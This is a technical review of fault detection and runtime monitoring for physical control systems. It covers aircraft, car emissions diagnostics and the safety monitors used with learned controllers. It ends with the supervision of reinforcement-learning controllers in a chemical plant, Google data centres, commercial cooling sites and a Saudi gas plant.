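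These figures are respectable, but Airbus might not hurry to adopt the detector. The company would have to certify a statistical method to supplement a subtraction that already works, and in five of the 16 cases the new method would be no faster. In 2017 the detector was at readiness level 5. Zolghadri says composite materials create a need for lower structural loads, so their increasing use could strengthen the case for the detector.

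### What has changed since 2015

The A350's success hasn't visibly led to wide use of model-based detectors on other airliners. RECONFIGURE, a successor to ADDSAFE, ran from 2013 to 2016 and studied how an aircraft could keep helping its pilots after a fault. Airbus also began to explore methods that need less modelling. *A Data-Driven Approach to Detect Faults in the Airbus Flight Control System* (Goupil, Urbano and Tourneret, 2016) proposes one for oscillatory failures, the fault for which Airbus had its best model-based detectors.

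In slides for the ICINCO 2019 conference, Zolghadri still described the fault management algorithms in flight-critical systems as relatively simple, and certification as a major barrier and cost. He said engineers design most of these systems with ad hoc rules to avoid known problems, then search for unknown ones through extensive simulation. Goupil and Zolghadri (2022), in *The challenge of advanced FDI algorithms for aircraft systems*, argue that the "Achilles' heel" of academic methods is that academics often underestimate the issues that decide whether a design survives final testing.

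The most recent assessment, *A review of fault management issues in aircraft systems* (Zolghadri, 2024), again finds a noticeable disparity between academic methods, now including those that learn from data, and the needs of aviation. Zolghadri expects demand to grow as aircraft become more autonomous and airlines consider flying with a single pilot, and he recommends combining models with data under human supervision. His forecast deserves some caution, because in 2011 he also gave several reasons for optimism about the coming years.

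Most of this record comes from a small group of people. Goupil and Zolghadri wrote or co-wrote much of it, and both helped develop the methods they describe. They write openly about the field's failures in general but say much less about particular ones. *Practical design considerations for successful industrial application of model-based fault detection techniques*, for example, draws lessons from A380 flight tests, with case studies from the same Airbus–Bordeaux partnership. There is no comparable public account of what went wrong with the nine ADDSAFE designs that Airbus did not select.

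Certification is a partial check on the success stories, since a regulator had to accept the A350 detector before it could fly. But outsiders can't tell from certification how many real faults the detector has found or how many false alarms airlines have had. The record is also mainly European, as Zolghadri acknowledges, so it offers little evidence about detectors that Boeing or military manufacturers may use without publicizing them.

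### Emissions law and car engines

Carmakers had a more direct reason to install fault detectors because regulators required them. A worn catalyst or a faulty sensor can greatly increase a car's pollution without the driver noticing, so few drivers would pay for a device that detects it. California was the first to require detection. Second-generation on-board diagnostics (OBD-II) became standard on new cars across the United States with the 1996 model year, and the European Union adopted similar rules for petrol cars from 2000. For many faults, the American rules require the engine computer to turn on a warning lamp before emissions exceed about one and a half times the legal limit.

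A carmaker can't legally sell a car without a detector that finds the faults listed in the rules, so it doesn't have to show that the detector pays for itself. The rules let the manufacturer choose how to detect those faults, so engineers use a model where it is the cheapest way to comply.

Many of these diagnostics are simple. The computer detects a misfire because the crankshaft slows slightly when a cylinder fails to fire, and it judges the catalyst by comparing oxygen sensors before and after it. The air intake offers a better example of a residual from a physical model. A four-stroke engine draws in air at a rate of roughly

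m = η·V·N·p / (2·R·T)

where V is the engine's displacement, N its speed in revolutions per second, p and T the pressure and temperature in the intake manifold, and R the gas constant for air. The factor η, which engineers measure on a test engine, allows for cylinders that don't fill completely. For a 2-litre engine at 3,000 revolutions a minute, with a manifold at 50 kilopascals and 27 °C and η at 0.85, the result is about 25 grams of air a second. If the airflow sensor reads 20, the residual is 5.

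A faulty airflow sensor could cause this residual, but so could a leak that lets in air behind the throttle. A second model, which calculates the flow through the throttle from its opening and the pressures on either side, can tell the two apart. If the throttle model gives 25, the sensor is probably wrong. If it gives 20, the extra air is probably coming through a leak. General Motors uses checks of this kind in production cars, comparing measured airflow and manifold pressure with several modelled values and diagnosing the fault from which values disagree.

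Some of these checks are borderline under the working definition of model-based detection. The airflow equation has no dynamics, so it resembles the valve and material-balance checks in ExxonMobil's refinery system more than an observer. When engineers also model how the manifold fills and empties, the check becomes a full parity equation or observer. The driver sees only a warning lamp, so outsiders cannot easily tell how many production cars use the dynamic version.

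Mass production makes modelling affordable. If a carmaker spends $10 million on engine models and their calibration and sells a million cars with that engine, the cost is $10 a car. A refinery that wants a model of its only cracking unit has to bear the whole cost. The carmaker can also fit damaged parts to a test car and check that the warning lamp comes on. No refinery manager would allow such a test on a working unit. Aircraft makers are in between because they build hundreds of aircraft of one type, each with several similar actuators.

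However, a shared model has to fit every healthy car. If differences in manufacturing and wear make the true airflow vary by 5 per cent between healthy engines, a threshold of 3 per cent would turn on the warning lamp in many sound cars. If a million cars had that engine, one false alarm a year per thousand cars would send a thousand owners to a garage each year. The law requires monitors to detect only faults large enough to raise emissions substantially, so engineers can often set thresholds well above the normal variation.

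Cars also show that the scope of a model matters. *Diagnostics and prognostics for complex systems* (Soleimani, Campean and Neagu, 2021) uses road vehicles as its example of a complex system and calls it difficult and unrealistic to model such systems' behaviour mathematically. Those systems have many interacting subsystems, whereas the airflow check covers only a length of pipe, a throttle and some cylinders. The paper also notes that physics-based methods mostly apply to a particular failure. This is a disadvantage for researchers who want a general method, but it suits a carmaker with a list of faults that the law requires it to detect.

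## How monitors check a learned controller's assumed dynamics, and what tests found

The detectors in refineries, aircraft and cars detect broken parts, whereas monitors for learned controllers should raise an alarm when the controller's model is wrong, even if nothing has broken. Tests, mostly in simulation, show that these monitors can detect a large, sudden change within a few samples. There is much less evidence that the alarms come early enough to prevent harm, and hardly any about false alarms over months of ordinary operation.

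### Why the guarantee depends on a model

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error, rewarding actions that lead to good results. The resulting controller is often a neural network whose behaviour nobody can predict in every situation. Engineers can put a filter between the network and the machine so that they don't need to prove anything about the network itself. The filter allows any action they have proved safe in the current state and blocks all others.

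The proof relies on equations for how the machine responds, so it covers the real machine only as far as those equations describe it adequately (*Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems*, 2019). If the real system doesn't fit the model, the proof no longer guarantees anything about it (Mitsch and Platzer, *ModelPlex*, 2016).

### Refuting a model

Suppose the proof assumes that the machine obeys

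x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), with |w(t)| ≤ ε

The model assumes that x(t+1) = f(x(t), u(t)) + w(t), where f predicts the next state from the present state and input, and w is everything the prediction leaves out, with size at most ε. After each step, the monitor computes the size of the prediction error, x(t+1) − f(x(t), u(t)). If it is larger than ε, no permitted value of w can explain it, so the model is wrong. Control theorists call this model invalidation. A smaller error doesn't confirm the model, because it shows only that the model fits the data for that one state and input, as many other models would.

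This is an ordinary residual, but the monitor is meant to detect model mismatch, which is a nuisance in fault detection. It therefore doesn't have to distinguish a modelling error from a fault, which was impossible in the one-state plant at a steady operating point.

However, engineers can no longer choose the threshold freely, because ε comes from the safety proof. If they raised only the threshold, the controller could keep running when its safety guarantee no longer applied. To raise it safely, they have to repeat the proof with a larger ε, which usually makes the controller more cautious.

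### Braking on a wet road

Suppose a learned controller drives a car at 20 m/s (72 km/h), and a filter applies the brakes when an obstacle is within the car's stopping distance. The safety proof assumes that the brakes slow the car by at least 6 m/s², so the stopping distance is at most 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m. On a wet road the brakes slow the car by only 4 m/s², and it needs 50 m to stop. If the filter starts braking when the obstacle is 33.3 m away, the car hits it at about 11.5 m/s (42 km/h).

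The monitor reads the speed every 0.1 s, and each reading may be wrong by up to 0.05 m/s. In the first 0.1 s of braking, the car loses 0.4 m/s, but under the model it would lose at least 0.6. If the readings show a drop of 0.4, the true drop is at most 0.5, so the monitor has refuted the model. In the worst case, the errors in the two readings add up and the measured drop is 0.5, which a true drop of 0.6 could also have produced. The monitor then refutes the model at the next reading, because the total measured drop is at most 0.9 m/s and under the model it would be at least 1.1.

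The alarm therefore comes within 0.2 s, and it can't come on a dry road as long as the sensor is as accurate as the engineers assumed. The alarm is correct for a model-invalidation monitor, but it would count as a false alarm for a fault detector because nothing on the car has broken.

The alarm does not shorten the stopping distance. After 0.1 s, the car still needs 48 m to stop, and the obstacle is 31 m away. The controller could still try to steer around it. On later approaches, it could also keep the car below 16.3 m/s, a speed from which the car can stop in 33.3 m on this road.

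Before the filter applied the brakes, the data contained no information about them. A car cruising at 20 m/s produces the same readings on a wet road as on a dry one, so an hour without an alarm is no evidence that the brakes will work. Deliberately braking for 0.2 s would have revealed the problem, but it would also have slowed the car by 0.8 m/s and perhaps surprised a driver behind.

The engineers could have assumed 4 m/s² from the start. The monitor would then correctly raise no alarm on the wet road, but the car would have to keep a 50 m gap on dry roads too.

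Smaller violations take longer to detect but do less harm. If the brakes slow the car at 5.9 m/s², the monitor might need about 2 s to confirm the violation, and the car would stop only 0.6 m too far along.

### Guaranteed detection in a heated building

Engineers originally used invalidation to test a model before designing a controller with it. *Guaranteed Model-Based Fault Detection in Cyber-Physical Systems* (Harirchi and Ozay, 2016) applies it while the system runs, checking a whole window of measurements at a time. A computer searches for any combination of starting state, sensor noise, parameter errors and operating modes that stays within the stated bounds and reproduces the data. If none exists, the data are inconsistent with the model. The search is a mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables, here the ones that select the mode, must be whole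 numbers.

Harirchi and Ozay also work out how long detection can take. They call a fault T-detectable if no sequence of T samples could have come from both the healthy and the faulty system. A monitor that keeps only the latest T samples is then certain to detect a lasting fault within T samples. In the braking example T is 3, because three speed readings are always enough once the brakes are on. Designers usually analyse residual-based detectors only over unlimited time, so they can't give such a deadline.

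The main test simulates four rooms heated by two pumps that send warm water past concrete slabs. The second pump's valve sticks halfway, which halves the heat transfer but can leave the temperatures within a reasonable range. Harirchi and Ozay calculated a T of 8 samples, or 40 minutes at one sample every five minutes. The calculation took 37 seconds, compared with nearly three hours using their earlier method. The fault began at sample 51, and the monitor detected it at sample 53, about ten minutes later.

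T depends heavily on which sensors are used. When the calculation allows for noise and uncertainty, T is more than 100 samples, or over eight hours, if the building measures only the four room temperatures. If it instead measures the temperatures of two rooms and the slab heated by the second pump, T is 7 samples. Without noise or uncertainty, T would be two samples for both sets of sensors, so a test on perfect data would not have shown the difference.

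In another version of the fault, the valve closes properly but opens only halfway. No finite T exists, because the healthy and faulty systems behave identically as long as the second pump stays off. As with the brakes, the monitor could detect the fault only once the system used the faulty part. In the simulation, the pump stayed off for the first 30 samples, and the monitor detected the fault as soon as the pump ran.

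Harirchi and Ozay write that a false alarm never occurs. This follows from the mathematics, but only while every assumption in the model is true. One assumption is that the outside air stays between 9.5 and 10.5 °C. On a colder night, the monitor could report a fault while both valves are working, and a building manager would call that a false alarm. Assuming a wider temperature range would prevent this but could make detection slower.

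The example has no learned controller, and the simulation ends with detection, so it does not test what the building should do about the valve.

### ModelPlex and a simulated water tank

ModelPlex connects invalidation to a safety proof. An engineer models the controller and the physics, and uses a theorem prover (a program that checks every logical step) to prove that the modelled system stays safe. ModelPlex then derives monitors from the model and proves them correct.

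Mitsch and Platzer illustrate this with a tank whose water level x must stay between 0 and m. At least once every τ seconds, the controller chooses a flow f, which is negative when the tank drains. Slightly simplified, the three monitors check these conditions:

| Monitor | Condition | What a violation means |
|---|---|---|
| Controller monitor | −1 ≤ f ≤ (m − x)/τ | The chosen flow could overfill the tank before the next decision |
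| Model monitor | new level = old level + f × elapsed time | The tank did not respond as the model predicts |
| Prediction monitor | x + (f + δ)τ ≤ m | An unmodelled inflow of up to δ could overfill the tank before the next decision |

In practice, the model monitor has to allow some deviation from the exact equality, because the model leaves out some physical effects. Mitsch and Platzer reject the simpler option of monitoring the safety condition itself, x ≤ m, because the alarm would come only after the tank had overflowed.

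The model monitor can have a similar problem because it compares two measurements, so it detects a deviation only after the deviation has affected the tank. Mitsch and Platzer therefore guarantee safety after an alarm only if the deviation is bounded, and they use the prediction monitor to keep enough distance from the limit. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) likewise describes a model violation as one that would have been recoverable if the fallback had stepped in when the violation began, before any sensor could have shown it.

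Mitsch and Platzer report one simulation run, in which the tank's level limit was 1 and the controller made a decision every two seconds. At 4 s the controller monitor rejected an unsafe flow, and a fail-safe action drained the tank. At 12 s an unexpected inflow of 0.05 a second began. The model monitor detected it at 14 s, the next time it ran, when the inflow had already added 0.1 to the level. The fail-safe action again kept the level within the limit, but only because the tank had room for that increase. One run is too few to estimate a false-alarm rate, and the simulation did not include the prediction monitor.

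The paper measures some of the modelling effort. The safety proof took 38 steps for the water tank, 969 for a cruise control and 3,350 for a ground robot. Once a proof existed, a newer version of the software generated controller monitors automatically in less than half a minute. Model monitors were harder to generate. For a system that adapts a car's speed to the speed limit, the older software needed 335 manual steps and produced a formula with 19,850 operators. A plant manager would want to know how many hours people spent writing the models and finding the proofs, but Mitsch and Platzer don't record this.

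*A Formal Safety Net for Waypoint Following in Ground Robots* (Bohrer, Tan and colleagues, 2019) later extended the method's guarantees to the machine code that runs on the robot. WPI's *Verified Execution for Differential Dynamic Logic* describes tests of code generated this way, in a simulator and on a small ground robot with a Raspberry Pi computer. A small robot is a reasonable place to start, but unlike many machines, it can stop when an alarm sounds.

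### A learned cruise control

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Formal Methods* (Fulton and Platzer, 2018) added these monitors to a controller that learns. While the model monitor detects no violation, the learner may choose only actions that the controller monitor allows. After a violation, it may choose any action, which is the opposite of switching to a cautious fallback controller. Fulton and Platzer argue that once the model is wrong, the proof no longer gives a reason to prefer the actions that the controller monitor allows.

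That argument is logically correct, but acting on it would be risky for the car on the wet road. The proof about braking no longer holds, yet braking is still much better than accelerating.

Fulton and Platzer tested the method in a simulation of one car following another. The learner used Q-learning, which stores the expected reward for each action in each state. After training, they ran the controller from 12,848 starting states, leaving out those from which a crash was unavoidable. In half of the experiments, the simulator moved the cars two units closer together with a probability of 5 per cent, which the model did not allow for. The table gives the results after 100,000 training steps.

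| Simulated road | Learner | Crashes | Loses the leading car | Follows steadily |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As modelled | With monitors | 0 | 12,375 | 473 |
| As modelled | Plain Q-learning | 10,492 | 2,284 | 72 |
| With disturbances | With monitors | 5 | 12,359 | 484 |
| With disturbances | Plain Q-learning | 10,561 | 2,242 | 45 |

The monitors greatly reduced crashes, but the plain learner was a weak baseline, since it still crashed from 82 per cent of the starting states after all its training. The monitored controller was safe mostly because it braked too much, and it lost the leading car from 96 per cent of the starting states. It still achieved steady following more often than the plain learner, so the monitors made the learner more useful as well as safer.

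The experiment also provides little evidence about the model monitor itself. Crashes had already fallen from 10,492 to zero on the road where the model was accurate, so the filter on actions accounts for nearly all the benefit. Fulton and Platzer don't report how often or how quickly the model monitor raised an alarm. They note that some ways of deriving a monitor make it conservative, so it can raise false alarms.

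When the probability of a disturbance rose to 50 per cent, the number of crashing states rose to 41. A modified version that rewarded the learner for returning to conditions the model described reduced the number to 34. The disturbances were sudden jumps rather than lasting changes such as weaker brakes, so the test doesn't show how the learner would perform with no modelled conditions to return to.

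Follow-up work has treated the model monitor in different ways. *Verifiably Safe Off-Model Reinforcement Learning* (2019) keeps it and proposes updating the model and the controller together while preserving the safety proof. *Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (2020) contrasts its method with Fulton and Platzer's use of both monitors. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) also builds on their framework and notes that software can extract an explicit fallback policy from a suitable proof, which would spare engineers from designing one separately.

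### Error bounds for learned models

Many learned controllers use a model that was itself learned from data, and nobody can derive ε for such a model from physics. Conformal prediction estimates a bound from the model's past errors. An engineer collects K errors on data that the model has not seen, sorts them by size and takes the one at position

r = ⌈(K + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. With 99 errors and α at 0.05, r is 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest error. If the new data come from the same conditions, the next error exceeds this bound with a probability of at most 5 per cent. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses a bound of this kind on the gap between a learned model and the true system. It then designs controllers that are stable and safe with high probability over a limited period.

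The method works with any model, including a neural network, but an alarm no longer proves the model wrong, because up to 5 per cent of healthy errors exceed the bound by design. A monitor that checked ten times a second could then raise 1,800 false alarms an hour. To reduce this to one a day, the engineer would need an α of about one in 864,000 and at least 864,000 healthy samples to calculate the bound. Collecting them would take at least a whole day of driving, in conditions that represent all later driving. Learning a model saves engineers from deriving equations, but they must collect and check this data instead.

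The guarantee also requires exchangeable data, meaning that the order of the data carries no information. *Certifiable Safe Model-Based Reinforcement Learning with Control-Affine Dynamics Approximation* (2026) warns that measurements from a moving system may easily violate this condition. A change in the dynamics violates it by definition. The guarantee therefore limits false alarms on a healthy machine but does not ensure that the monitor detects a change.

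Adaptive versions of the method adjust the bound as new errors arrive. *Staggered Integral Online Conformal Prediction for Safe Dynamics Adaptation* (2026) presents one for models that keep learning during operation, because the remaining error determines how large a safety margin the controller needs. But if the bound widens after a change, a monitor that only compares each error with the current bound could miss the change. It would be safer to compare the bound itself with the largest error the safety proof tolerates.

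*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (2026) addresses another old problem, that false alarms add up when a detector runs continuously. A barrier certificate is a function of the machine's state, and the safety argument holds only if the function's average change from step to step meets a condition. The monitor accumulates evidence against this condition and ends the episode (one run of the task) when the evidence crosses a threshold. If the condition holds, the probability of an alarm during the episode is at most α, however long the episode lasts. This improves on Bueno and colleagues' instant-by-instant calculation, but a robot that performs 1,000 episodes a day with α at 0.01 could still have ten false alarms a day.

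### Experiments with changing dynamics

Tests with abrupt changes make detectors look better than tests with gradual changes. *OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for detecting unfamiliar conditions in reinforcement learning, includes both. In one test, the observations shift suddenly to a new range, and detectors that use the normal range catch this almost perfectly. In another, the dynamics change gradually over 200 steps to imitate a joint that stiffens or loses its lubricant. At first the data are nearly indistinguishable from normal data, and detectors that check for single unusual readings find nothing. Methods that add up small errors over time suit this case better.

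The sudden shift is also easier to detect than a real change would be, because the benchmark alters the observations directly and does not recalculate how the controller would have responded. In a real machine, the controller might compensate for part of the change and hide it, as feedback did with the stuck valve in the heated tank.

*Online Change-point Detection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares detectors on groups of learning agents after a controlled change in their environment. It measures detection delay in episodes and counts alarms before the change as false. One combination of methods detected the change earlier than the alternative but raised roughly 300 alarms in total, before and after the change. With other settings, earlier detection again came only with more false and repeated alarms. Designers of fault detectors faced the same trade-off in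 the 1970s.

Some of the tests also resemble older ones. *Learning Cross-Coupled and Regime Dependent Dynamics for Aerial Manipulation* (2026) describes a monitor for a flying robot with an arm. Like Mehra and Peschon's 1971 method, it compares a model's prediction errors with their expected spread. It averages the result over recent samples and uses a separate threshold for each measured quantity, calibrated on normal data. The monitor checks for mismatch in several quantities at once, so one bad measurement is less likely to trigger it.

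The flying robot's monitor also guards against the problem of adaptive bounds. When the monitor detects a change, the main model's uncertainty increases so that it can learn faster, but the monitor calculates errors from a reference copy without this increase. An alarm therefore can't make later errors look normal.

*ARCADE* (2025) tested a real quadrotor that flew a figure of eight with a load swinging from a cable, then released the load just before the second lap. The release abruptly changed the ratio of thrust to mass. The quadrotor's learned model allows for such sudden changes and updates itself as new data arrive. In separate tests on recorded flights, the model had the lowest prediction error of the compared methods for every load. Dropping a load is a realistic disturbance, but it changes the motion immediately, so it is closer to the benchmark's sudden shift than to gradual bearing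 wear.

No passive monitor can detect a dormant change, which *Diagnose, Recover, Certify* (2026) defines as one where the original and the changed system produce statistically identical data under the controller's present behaviour. More data or a better test would not help. The weak brakes are dormant until someone uses them, and so is the half-opening valve until its pump runs. The paper concludes that the system has to intervene by trying actions that would reveal the change. Learned controllers may be especially exposed, since a well-trained one tends to repeat the same efficient behaviour and rarely uses its emergency manoeuvres.

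### What follows an alarm

A correct alarm is useful only if it leads to a better action. *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested the choice of action separately from detection. Its learner trains on stored experience, some of which becomes misleading when the machine changes. When the strength of an actuator's response changed permanently, the detector found the change one episode later in all five runs. But the program for handling the old data selected the better option in only three of them.

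The detector was as quick in both failures as in the successes. The program also required high enough values for the estimated size of the change and for a measure of how well the age of the data separated old conditions from new ones. In one failed run, both values were too low. In the other, the estimated size was high enough, but the second measure was 0.47, slightly worse than guessing. Five runs are too few to estimate a success rate, but they show that the response can be wrong even when detection is perfect.

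Switching to a fallback controller avoids this decision if the fallback can control the changed machine. *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-Following for Autonomous Vehicles* (Lin, Mitsch and colleagues, 2021) combines a monitor for a learned driving controller with a model-predictive fallback. Such a fallback relies on its own model, which must also be accurate.

*Active Reachability Learning for Humanoid Recoverability Monitoring* (2026) gives unusually clear figures on how well a fallback works. Its monitor predicts whether a walking robot can still avoid a fall, and switches to a balancing policy if the prediction is bad or too uncertain. It does not check a model of the dynamics. The monitor raised no false alarms during undisturbed walking or gentle pushes. It reduced failures at every level of disturbance, especially for a walking policy with noisy and interrupted sensor data.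 Under the most severe disturbances, a confident prediction of failure came an average of 0.58 s before the robot's torso hit the ground.

These results seem to come from simulation, because the paper predicts a lower failure rate on the real robot. This prediction assumes that the real dynamics lie well within the range used in training. A model-invalidation monitor could check that assumption, so the two kinds of monitor could work together.

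Robot arms are an easier setting. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (2026), a survey, reports that runtime monitoring has worked on real robots with one and two arms. According to the survey, runtime monitoring can handle more complex systems than full verification can, but gives weaker guarantees. The survey also notes that the system can halt after an error so that a person can step in. Halting is a good response when the arm is holding a cup over a table, but a walking robot or a car at speed needs some way to keep control.

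*Physical AI* (2026), a survey, points out that a successful stop may still leave the task unfinished. It also warns that one failure in sensing, modelling or timing can disable both the filter and the fallback. In the braking example, the fallback is to brake, so the wet road that makes the controller's model wrong also weakens the fallback.

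## How learned controllers in service are supervised

Companies that run learned controllers on real equipment supervise them with limits on the controller's actions, the plant's existing alarms and shutdown systems, and operators who can switch the controller off. None of the main public accounts describes a monitor that takes control away when the plant stops responding as the controller's model predicts. Most of these accounts come from companies that built or bought the controllers, and a press release could easily omit such a monitor. But the most detailed account, from two cooling plants, lists the reasons for ending AI control, and prediction error isn't among them.

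### A distillation column in Japan

The longest-running example is at Yokkaichi, Japan, where ENEOS Materials purifies butadiene for synthetic rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves on one distillation column about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. PID control and the plant's more advanced controllers had not fully solved this problem, according to Control Global's 2026 article *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*. Yokogawa, the automation company that supplied the learned controller, sponsored the article.

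Yokogawa trained the controller by reinforcement learning on a simulator of the plant. For six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted by hand. The controller then ran the valves on its own for 35 days in early 2022. Operators never took over during that time, and all the product met specification. Yokogawa (2023) announced the controller's formal adoption after almost a year of tests, and by 2026 it had been in use for more than four years. The companies report that it uses about 40 per cent less steam than manual control.

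Most of the safeguards were already in the plant. Fixed rules limit the controller's output, although the accounts don't give the limits. The control system's alarms and interlocks (automatic devices that block or shut down dangerous operation) stay active. Operators can also stop the AI and return to ordinary operation, which for these two valves presumably means setting them by hand. This fallback may get worse with time, since operators who haven't adjusted the valves for four years will be out of practice.

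At first, operators were also the most sensitive monitor. During the 35-day run, several phoned a colleague to ask whether they could stop the AI, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* reports that operators are now comfortable with the AI and plant staff rate its reliability at 100 per cent. If operators had stopped it each time they were nervous, many of those stops would have been false alarms. But staff who trust a controller completely are unlikely to notice when it starts to go wrong.

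The two Yokogawa accounts seem to disagree about how well the controller worked after changes to the plant. The 2023 announcement says the same model could stay in use after modifications during a maintenance shutdown, but the later case study says a new, more stable version started work after the shutdown, in April 2022. Perhaps the company regards the refined version as the same model. If so, the year of stable operation doesn't show that the original version would have worked after the modifications. None of the accounts mentions checking during operation whether the column still responds like the simulator.

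### Government guidelines and the trained range

The engineers checked the model before it took control. In Hydrocarbon Processing's *The Impact of AI on Industry* (2023), Yokogawa's Hiroshi Tanoguchi says that the company verified the model with the help of Japanese government guidelines on the reliability of AI. The guidelines were not fully independent of the two companies, because the Yokogawa manager who proposed the project and a manager at the chemical company had earlier worked together on the committee that wrote them, according to Yokogawa's case study.

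*Summary of Reliability Assessment Practical Examples* (Japan's Liaison Council of Three Ministries on Disaster Prevention of Petroleum Complexes, 2021) gives examples of how companies applied the guidelines. For the butadiene column, the safety goals were to keep the controller's output within a safe range and its accuracy above a certain level. The developers planned to test the controller on a year of past plant data. The summary doesn't say whether anyone would keep measuring its accuracy once it was running.

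A separate project by the oil company ENEOS Corporation and the AI company Preferred Networks came closer to checking the model. Their controller was meant to send its settings directly to a plant and to report when conditions fell outside the range covered by its training. The developers also wanted to limit how often it classified unfamiliar conditions as familiar. These were design goals in 2021, and the summary gives no results.

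Even a perfect check of this kind could miss a change in the dynamics. If it tested each variable separately, it would miss the heated tank's stuck valve, just as limit checking does. To catch that fault, it would also have to learn which combinations of values are normal.

### Cooling Google's data centres

In 2018 Google let an AI system directly control the cooling in several of its data centres. Every five minutes, neural networks predicted how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature, and the system chose the most efficient action that met the safety constraints. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports average energy savings of about 30 per cent after nine months, up from 12 per cent at the start.

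Google's AI controller has eight safety mechanisms. The system discards actions in which it has low confidence, and both the AI and the local control system check each action against constraints. If the AI violates a safety constraint, control automatically passes to a neutral state. Operators can also end AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rules then take over. Google accepted smaller savings by keeping the AI within a narrower operating range than it could have used.

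None of the eight mechanisms compares past predictions with what happened. The confidence estimate can't replace this comparison, because a network can be confident and wrong if the plant has changed since training.

Sources disagree about whether this system used reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) doesn't count it as confirmed, because it may have been a form of predictive control. But a later paper from the same companies describes its own reinforcement-learning algorithm as similar to the one in the data centres. The distinction makes little difference to supervision, because in either case the controller chose its actions with a model learned from data.

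### Two buildings with a detailed record

That later paper is *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, by Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022). DeepMind and Google worked with Trane, a building-systems company, to control the chillers of a university campus and of a building with shops, apartments and a clinic. Each trial lasted about three months. The AI and Trane's ordinary controller alternated daily, so the AI ran the chillers for roughly 45 days per site. It used about 9 per cent less energy at one site and 13 per cent less at the other than Trane's controller, which Trane had already tuned for the trial.

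Every five minutes the AI chose 12 settings, such as water temperatures and the number of pumps to run. It had to obey 59 constraints on its actions, which the software could guarantee, and 24 on later sensor readings, which it could only predict. Ten neural networks, trained on the same data from different starting points, made each prediction. The software allowed an action only if

μ + σ ≤ u

where μ is the average of the ten predictions, σ their spread and u the limit. Suppose that the water must stay at or below 45 °F and the average prediction is 44.3 °F. The action is allowed if the spread is 0.5 °F, but not if it is 1 °F.

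The spread is a good warning of unfamiliar conditions, where the networks have little data and their predictions tend to differ. It is less useful when familiar conditions start to produce different results. If mineral scale fouls a chiller, all ten networks will still give similar predictions for a clean one.

The fallback was Trane's ordinary controller, a set of rules called the sequence of operations. It ran the plant by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the AI take over. Luo and colleagues give these reasons for returning to it:

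- The AI had violated a constraint by more than a tolerable amount.
- The AI had produced no action, because of a software bug or because the constraints contradicted each other.
- Trane or the AI team was uncomfortable with its recommendations.

The first trigger is limit checking. It is reasonable for a building, where slightly warm water does little harm and the fallback works as well after a small violation as before it. In a car on a wet road, the fallback has less time to act.

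Some of the trouble came from the constraints. The facility managers had never had to write down their requirements so exactly, and their first versions were sometimes so tight that no action was permitted or that even Trane's own controller violated them. The engineers fixed this by working with Trane to relax the constraints. Luo and colleagues don't say how often control returned to the fallback or how many of those returns were false alarms.

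### The residuals nobody used as an alarm

These trials already produced the data for a simple model check. The networks predicted energy use and the highest or lowest value of each constrained reading over the next 15 minutes. Afterward, the computer had the actual values and could have subtracted the predictions from them. Luo and colleagues don't mention an alarm on these residuals. The predictive controllers in refineries are a similar missed opportunity.

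They may have had good reasons. With 25 predictions every five minutes, a monitor would make 7,200 checks a day. A three-sigma threshold would give about 19 false alarms a day even if the errors were Gaussian, and each one could end the building's energy savings until somebody switched the AI back on. The plant also changed often. Chillers lose efficiency over months or years as they foul, then recover at once when someone cleans them. Sensors drift until a technician recalibrates them. Engineers also changed the software that passed the AI's commands to the equipment several times during the trials. A model-invalidation monitor would correctly raise an alarm after a cleaning, but a building manager would not want to lose the AI because a chiller had improved.

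The team retrained the networks every day instead. This lets the networks follow gradual changes, but they adapt slowly to sudden ones. A day provides about 300 samples and a month about 10,000, so on the morning after a cleaning, only about 3 per cent of the last month's data describes the clean chiller.

Retraining can also hide a fault. In one example, a chiller's own temperature sensor read 2 °F higher than the sensor on the main supply pipe, which was used to check that the water met its 45 °F limit. The AI learned to set the chiller to 47 °F, which gave a reading of 45 °F on the main pipe. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful discovery, and it did save energy, but a fault detector would have reported the disagreement between the sensors. If the main sensor was wrong, the water was too warm. If a technician later corrected the chiller's sensor, a setting of 47 °F would produce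 water at 47 °F until the AI learned the new relation between the sensors.

One check took place before each new model went into use. Early versions predicted well, but their predictions hardly depended on the AI's possible actions. Trane's controller had kept many settings constant, so the networks could predict its results from the weather and the building's load alone. A monitor that measured only prediction errors under Trane's controller would have detected no problem, and the model would have failed as soon as the AI relied on it to choose an action.

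The team therefore wrote tests of cause and effect, using a few dozen relations that cooling engineers and past data supported. For example, two chillers should use more energy than one at a load of about 200 tons, but less at 800 tons. The team then decided whether to deploy a new model based mainly on its average error on these tests. The tests check the assumed dynamics against what engineers already know, so they can't detect a recent change in the plant.

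The AI's exploration may have helped with that. It tried a promising but uncertain action 5 per cent of the time, or about 14 times on each day it was in control. These actions can reveal changes that routine behaviour would not. Such experiments are less risky in a cooling plant than in an aircraft.

### A Saudi gas plant

A newer deployment is much larger but less well documented. Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* (2025) reports that several learned controllers now run the unit that removes acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili plant. Yokogawa used the same algorithm as at Yokkaichi, trained the controllers on a simulator and introduced them in three phases. In early results, the unit used 10 to 15 per cent less steam and amine (the liquid that absorbs the acid gases) and about 5 per cent less electricity, but a detailed evaluation was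 still under way.

| | Yokkaichi column | Google data centres | Two Trane sites | Fadhili gas plant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
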